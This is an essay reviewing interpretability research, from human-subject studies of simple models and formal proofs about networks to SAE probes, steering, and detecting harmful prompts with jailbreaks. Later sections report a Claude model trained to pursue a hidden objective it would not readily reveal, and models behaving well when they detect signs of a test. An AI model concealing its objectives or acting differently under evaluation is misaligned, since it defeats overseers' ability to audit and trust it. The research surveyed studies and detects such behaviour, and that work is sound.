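Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) describes the essay as a working hypothesis and says that a companion paper will set out the language-model experiments. IBTimes UK also described that paper as forthcoming, so outsiders could judge only the essay's summary figures.

The essay may be compatible with the older results. Bricken and colleagues found neurons with several unrelated meanings in a model that had only 512 neurons, which may be too few to give each meaning its own. Cammarata says larger models learn neurons with narrower meanings. If so, superposition could be common in the small models researchers like to study and much less of an obstacle in the large ones people use.

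Readable neurons would not make a short description either, since each neuron has two poles to label and a model with a million neurons has two million. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles stayed unexplained, that would leave 40,000 to 80,000. Nanda's main worry is that no one could then guarantee a complete picture. He says a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless but could serve a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks. Either Nanda or the researcher Jacob Hilton (press reports differ) made the related point that labelling neurons is only a start, because a model's behaviour depends on how they work together in circuits.

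## Experiments on how people understand simple models

Researchers who prune a program to three lines or fit a ten-node formula usually assume that people will understand the result. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) traces this assumption to early work on symbolic regression, which linked concise equations with interpretable ones. The paper argues for defining interpretability by mechanism instead. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues (2026) write that symbolic regression aims for models that a person can inspect all at once and use to calculate the output for a given input. Only experiments with readers can show whether people can do this.

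Experimenters mainly use three tasks. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that refuses applicants who earn less than 20,000 a year or have unpaid debts. In a prediction task, participants work out the tree's decision for an applicant who earns 25,000 and has no unpaid debts. In a counterfactual task, they judge whether a change, such as a new unpaid debt, would alter the decision. In an error-detection task, they try to notice bad decisions, such as refusing someone with a low income but large savings. Participants need only the tree for the first two tasks, but they also need knowledge of the world to notice a mistake.

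### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The short version of the model starts from a constant and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The long version keeps those two coefficients and adds six for other inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

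Some people could see the model's coefficients, while others saw only its price. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each. For the ten ordinary apartments in the test, both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed. People first guessed the model's price, then saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

| What people saw | Number of people | Guessing the model's price |
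|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | 248 | best |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | 247 | in between |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | 247 | worst |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | 256 | in between |
| No model | 252 | not asked |

The people who did worst had everything they needed to calculate the exact answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten.

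Being able to predict the short model's output did not help people use it. For ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it. But the estimates of people who saw two coefficients were no closer to the model's price than those of people who saw eight inputs and no coefficients.

To test error detection, the researchers used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model overprice it because they add $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not clearly differ in how closely they followed the model.

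The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The fourth experiment had 800 people and used only the two-input model, and visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the error. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of this disadvantage, and the rest was not statistically significant.

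Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information. That fits the poor results with eight coefficients, but two coefficients are not much information. Alternatively, people who can follow a calculation may check the arithmetic and forget to ask whether the answer makes sense. The warning would help in either case.

The coefficients did help the researchers, who chose the unusual apartments because they could see how much weight the model gives to bathrooms. A short formula may therefore be more useful to someone looking for a model's weaknesses than to someone using the model case by case. The experiments covered only linear models, house prices and people without special training.

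### What slows down readers of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slowed readers the most. They wrote sets of rules about the food and medicines that suit imaginary aliens, so readers could not rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that a grumpy alien on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. Unlike in a rule list, the order of the rules did not matter, so readers could scan for the one that applied.

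People chose a suitable item, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The table gives the average extra time for correct answers.

| Addition to the rules | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
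| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "bad day" for "rainy and grumpy". Going from one new concept to five slowed people by more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten slowed them by less than 10. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when they used a name defined on a separate line. This is surprising, because programmers often name intermediate steps to make code easier to read.

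The comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite fair, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that readers had to work through every concept, whereas readers could skip most of the extra lines. The results may show mainly that steps readers have to carry out add more difficulty than steps they can ignore. A count of rules or lines doesn't distinguish these, which is also why Guidotti and colleagues warned that the total number of conditions in a rule list can mislead.

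None of these additions clearly reduced accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, and people got more of them wrong.

Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. Many of them were probably rushing to get paid, but the results still describe only people who could already use such rules.

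### Tables, trees and preferences

The same logic can be easier to use in one layout than in another. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats using inexperienced readers. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and the verdict for each. According to Lage and colleagues, people answered more accurately with tables on a credit-scoring task and preferred them. Lage and colleagues also mention an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so the best layout probably depends on the task. In other work they cite, people sometimes found larger models more interpretable than smaller ones.

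People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. On tabular data, LIME's explanations improved both people's predictions and their answers to counterfactual questions. But people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with counterfactual questions. Explanations that combined several methods received some of the best ratings but produced no obvious improvement. In the experiments that used questions about aliens, ratings of difficulty did roughly follow response times, though Lage and colleagues point out that taking longer on a question also lowered people's hourly pay.

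### Readers of formulas

Researchers have rarely tested how well people read formulas. The most direct evidence comes from Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, who collected 2,672 answers from 334 people in an online survey. They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked two kinds of multiple-choice questions. One kind was about the output, for example which of four numbers is closest to

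(5x1 + 1) / cos(x2 − 3.14)

when x1 is 8 and x2 is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other kind was about how a formula behaves over a range, for instance whether it always has a value and stays within limits.

They gave each type of formula a score out of 100, based on the share of correct answers and on how confident people were. They then fitted a formula to the scores:

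score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × special operations − 4.5 × nestings

Special operations, such as sines and roots, are any operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A nesting is one special operation directly inside another, as in sin(sin(x)).

This formula subtracts 0.9 points for adding a constant to an expression, which adds two nodes and one operation. It subtracts at least 4.1 points for taking the sine of the expression, which adds only one node, and 8.6 points if the expression is already a sine. Counting nodes would therefore penalize the constant twice as much as the sine, although the sine was several times worse for readers.

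The scores are only a rough guide, because the fitted formula explains about half of the variation and has an average error of 26 per cent. Virgolin and colleagues recruited mostly through universities, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit, so their participants were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people.

Virgolin and colleagues also used the scores instead of the usual node count in a search for formulas. On the Tower dataset, the more accurate formulas from the usual search had a median of 6 nodes and lost 8.4 points for complexity. The new search found formulas with 9 nodes that lost only 3.8 points and had a lower error. On an airfoil dataset, the new search was also more accurate, but its formulas lost more points than the usual ones (5.5 against 2.3). Virgolin and colleagues judged the new formulas to be arguably more interpretable, but did not test them on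 readers.

Controlled tests of people reading extracted programs or circuit diagrams are even rarer. Bricken and colleagues used blinded ratings of SAE features to measure how well one reader could interpret each feature, but they did not test whether he could predict the model's behavior.

### Two formulas with thirteen nodes

PySR's default complexity measure gives these two expressions the same value:

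3 + 2 × miles + 0.5 × minutes + 1.5 × suitcases

C·sin(sin(C·sin(x0))) + e^(C·x0)

The first expression is an invented taxi fare. The second is PySR's answer in a test reported in *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025), where each C stands for some constant. Both have 13 nodes, but the fare scores 73.5 points on the formula of Virgolin and colleagues, and PySR's answer scores 54.4. PySR's answer was also wrong. The true equation has one more node but only one special operation, and it includes a second variable that PySR's answer omits.

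*Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025), which presents a competitor to PySR, reports that PySR often returned more complex or oscillating formulas on the paper's datasets.

Even the survey-based score misses much of what makes the fare formula readable. Replacing miles, minutes and suitcases with x1, x2 and x3 would not change the score, because the formulas in the survey had no named quantities. A passenger who knows what the variables mean can see that longer trips cost more, and would notice if the sign in front of "miles" were negative. The variables in the formulas that Tan and colleagues fitted to MLP layers have no known meaning, so nobody can check those formulas this way.

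### Predicting an algorithm without reading it

People can sometimes predict a complicated model without any formula. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

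The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm's output well only if it met three conditions: it follows an idea that people already know, the idea is a single concept, and people apply it much as the algorithm does. Accuracy was highest when all three held and close to chance when any of them failed. People could predict some algorithms based on large language models but not some that only counted terms.

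People had difficulty guessing the rule from examples, but anyone who reads that an algorithm counts a certain word can predict its output by counting. The experiment shows that an algorithm can be computationally simple but hard to predict. It also shows a limit of prediction tasks, because someone who correctly predicts which posts a language model will classify as political may know nothing about how the model does it.

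### Language models as readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test explanations on a language model instead. The language model receives an explanation of another model and predicts that model's outputs on new inputs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how other models would answer altered questions. Showing GPT-5-mini the sentence that had most influenced the original answer improved its predictions. Rewriting such evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains.

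Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can predict a classifier's outputs well while largely ignoring the explanation they are given. They tested four language models on text classifiers, including one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the true answer would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, models given only a task description and the class names scored above 70 per cent. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both.

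Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four readers and worsened those of the fourth. In one test where the classes were dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sensible explanation linked dentists with teeth and dentistry, while a poor one contrasted them with professors and scholarship. The average score was 71.2 per cent with either explanation. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

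Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops a reader from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only linked each label to its real name, for instance "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every genuine explanation of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. All four readers were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion weights, and did not use step-by-step reasoning. More capable models might make better use of explanations.

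*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends automated readers by citing a positive correlation between their prediction scores and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. But Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them, so this correlation is weak support. A better check would give the same explanations to people and to language models and compare their predictions.

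None of these studies used formulas. A language model may be an especially poor stand-in for people in studies that do, because a model that can run code evaluates three nested sines as easily as a simple linear formula.

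## Whether explanations help to verify, predict and correct models

The apartment experiments showed that people can predict a model's output well without using the model any better. A more practical test of an explanation is whether someone can use it to, for example, prove that a model is safe, spot harmful requests or remove an unwanted behaviour. An engineer will also want to know whether another method works as well without the explanation.

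### A decision tree with a proof

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that copies networks into decision trees because trees are much easier to prove things about. The networks choose actions, such as where to move the paddle in the video game Pong.

1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records each situation and the action the network chose.
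2. VIPER fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays the game and gets into situations that the network would have avoided. VIPER records what the network would do there and adds this to the data.
4. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that plays best.

When it fits a tree, VIPER gives each situation the weight

weight = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

where the value of an action is the total score the network expects after taking it. If one move is worth 250 points and the worst move 10, the weight is 240. If the worst move is worth 249, the weight is 1, and the tree can afford a mistake. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

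The main proof is about a simpler version of Pong, in which one paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it returns within 40 steps. They wrote the tree and the rules of the game as linear inequalities and had the program Z3 search for a starting position from which the tree loses. If there is none, the tree is safe from all of the infinitely many starting positions, which test games could never cover.

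Z3 found that the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found a clearly bad action by the tree in this case and added one question at the top of the tree to prevent it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

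The original network did not lose from that position, so copying it into a tree introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues note that the network may have other faults that they cannot find. The proof covers only the tree playing the simplified game, so anyone who wants its guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network. The researchers had no exact rules for Atari Pong, so they could check only how much a situation can change before the tree changes its action.

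Such a proof doesn't require a person to understand the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees, although a computer can always trace the rules behind an action. The trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4 per cent less than the network, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it.

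### Proofs about the network itself

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved performance guarantees for networks without replacing them. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs. This is impossible for a model with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, so Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to shorten the proof. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21, 21 gets about 77 per cent of the attention the two share.

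They first proved that such a network is right on any list if it is right on certain related lists with at most three different numbers, which leaves far fewer lists to check. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance that attention hardly depends on the last number in the list.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
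| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without one trick for combining parts | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs establish less because a proof must use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Suppose a network's margin for the right answer is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. In one case the first part is 0 and the second is 10 or 11, and in the other the first part is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. The margin is always at least 10. But a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + 0 = 0, even though the two parts are never both 0.

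The trick in the table's last row avoids much of this loss by moving the average of the second part (10.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other) into the first part, which then equals 10.5 in both cases. The rest of the second part is at worst −0.5, so the proof recovers the full margin of 10. The trick works only because someone knows which number the second part mainly depends on.

Small unexplained errors are harder to deal with. If a network has 100 parts and each is off by 1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10. A proof that doesn't use the directions of the errors has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention head, whose behaviour comes from multiplying several tables of weights. A simple approximation of the final product was very accurate. When they approximated each table separately, the worst-case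 error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel. If so, the problem would get worse in networks with many layers.

Researchers can also use the guarantees to grade explanations. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that fitted their explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanism and lists later studies that use it. In one of them, from 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others explained networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no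 useful guarantee, which suggests they left out something important.

Unlike VIPER's proof, these guarantees apply to the trained network itself. But they require a task with a precisely defined right answer. Gross and colleagues leave larger models with MLP layers to future work.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE features help to detect users who want a chatbot to do something harmful. They compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity with weights fitted to labelled examples. A probe takes little compute to train and can be trained without explaining what the model is doing.

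They tested both on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The hardest test used sources of prompts and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

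The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features matched the probe on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on new ones. Smith and colleagues had instead expected a few meaningful features to carry over to new prompts better than a probe that could use any pattern in the model's activity. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

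Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. A probe trained on the activity as rebuilt by the SAE did almost as well as the original probe on familiar prompts, but scored about 0.05 lower on new ones. The model may also have no single concept that matches what the people who labelled the prompts meant by harmful intent.

SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before training the probe, so the probe's near-perfect score partly depends on the SAE. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simple methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They also found that SAEs did not consistently beat simple probes across a wide range of datasets.

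Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that recent tests may understate the practical value of SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism applies less to the DeepMind study, which used new jailbreaks to address this problem.

### Steering a model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting a concept and of making a model write about it, which they call steering. They used two Gemma models and 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

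score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. For example, a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
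| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This simple calculation beat the SAE at both tasks, even though Wu and colleagues had taken the concepts from the SAE's own feature labels.

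Bad labels explain much of the SAE's poor detection of concepts. When Wu and colleagues used examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. But the better-chosen features were no better at steering. Similarly, the linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but worse than the SAE at producing them. A pattern that reliably accompanies a concept may therefore have little influence on what the model writes.

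Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features using the tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs came close to LoRA. They claim in their subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting still did better. They also removed features with little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result therefore shows that an SAE contains some features that steer the model well, though not necessarily one for the concept an engineer needs. They suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions, but an engineer would still have good reason to choose prompting if it works better.

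SAEs have had some success at correcting models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites a study in which switching off SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider most such successes niche or contrived.

A classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies and used gender as a clue. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues read the labels of its features and switched off those related to gender. They didn't need examples that separated gender from profession, which another method might have required. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that switching off features will work on harder problems, but he thinks the argument for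 it still holds where no list of words would be enough.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a more open-ended test at Anthropic. Researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal. The model learned from invented documents that the systems scoring its answers favored odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it then tried to include them in its answers. Four teams were asked to find the objective without being told what it was.

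Three of the four teams succeeded. They had access to the model's internals and training data, and used SAEs along with other methods. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The exercise shows that more access helps, but not how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Marks later said that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, was a good alternative in this exercise. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought, and that interpretability is therefore somewhat less necessary. Only someone who has the data can search it, which usually excludes outside auditors. A search may also fail if an objective arises from training without any document describing it.

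Querying a model can be enough to find a flaw that shows clearly in its outputs, as it was in GPT-6 Astra's audits of the stroke models, but those models could not conceal anything.

Anthropic has since used interpretability in the safety tests it publishes with new models. One problem with such tests is that a model may behave well because it detects signs of a test. In an experiment reported in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with detecting those signs, and bad behaviour became more common in some tests. More realistic tests could also address this problem, but it would be hard to know whether they were realistic enough. The suppression experiment and the one on security features in Claude Mythos Preview gave researchers information that conversations alone might not have, but neither shows that the tools would find every serious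 problem.

### What interpretability should aim for

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose converting what networks learn into code and proving that the code meets a safety requirement. They argue that humans don't need to trust or even understand the AI that writes the code and the proof. A short program can check a proof even when finding it is very hard. VIPER and the binary addition program that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network are small examples of this approach.

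The main difficulty is stating the requirement. "The ball never gets past the paddle" translates easily into inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "never help anyone build a weapon" that way. A proof about a physical system also depends on an accurate description of the world, just as VIPER's proof depended on the rules of the simplified game. And to replace a language model with code, someone first has to extract nearly everything the model can do. The approach looks more promising for narrow components, such as a controller that decides when a machine has to stop.

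Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not deploy very powerful AI without understanding how it works. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* quotes the phrase with approval. Amodei hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. Neel Nanda replied in 2025 that it probably won't reliably detect deception, since researchers can't be sure they have found everything important in a model. He still wants to use it as one safeguard among several. The auditing exercise doesn't settle the disagreement, because the teams knew there was something to find.

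In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such understanding is possible. They compare AI models to weather systems and brains, whose behaviour depends on many weak interactions that no short account can include. They would rather study patterns across a whole model than take it apart piece by piece. Their view is consistent with the trouble researchers have had in explaining everything an SAE finds, and with the compounding errors in the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

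Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, answers that researchers can measure every part of an AI model exactly and repeat any experiment, and that biologists have made great progress on complex systems without either advantage. It also points to structure that researchers have already found, such as the helix on which some language models represent numbers. That explanation is less complete than Goodfire suggests, because nobody has located the step that adds two helices. Goodfire's case would be stronger if Cammarata is right that most neurons in large models have one main function.

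Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind now favour more pragmatic aims. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it would be easier to find useful tasks on which they beat simpler methods. Nanda told Marks that several things besides the harmful-intent result had changed his mind: several other practical tests had failed, known faults such as absorption were accumulating, and most of the good applications were in suggesting hypotheses. His team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others.

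Marks thinks Nanda's team chose the wrong kind of task. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at classifying prompts, because good labelled examples are enough to train the probe well. He expects interpretability to have more of an advantage where nobody can collect such examples. For instance, the available data might not show whether a model tells people what it believes or what it expects them to believe. Rohin Shah, another member of the DeepMind team, has questioned in similar debates how often it would be impossible to create the labelled examples.

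Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing, because two explanations of a model may predict the same behaviour in every test, and only examining its internals can then show which is right. He also expects real understanding to be more useful than today's shortcuts if future models differ greatly from current ones. His team's explanation of how a sparse model closes brackets partly supports his view, because it predicted mistakes that ordinary models also make.

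The extra computation that weight-sparse models need is a serious objection, and Marks raises another. He doubts that a complete and precise explanation would be much more valuable than a rough one, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. Proofs may be an exception, because when Gross and colleagues left out one trick for combining parts of their explanation, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.
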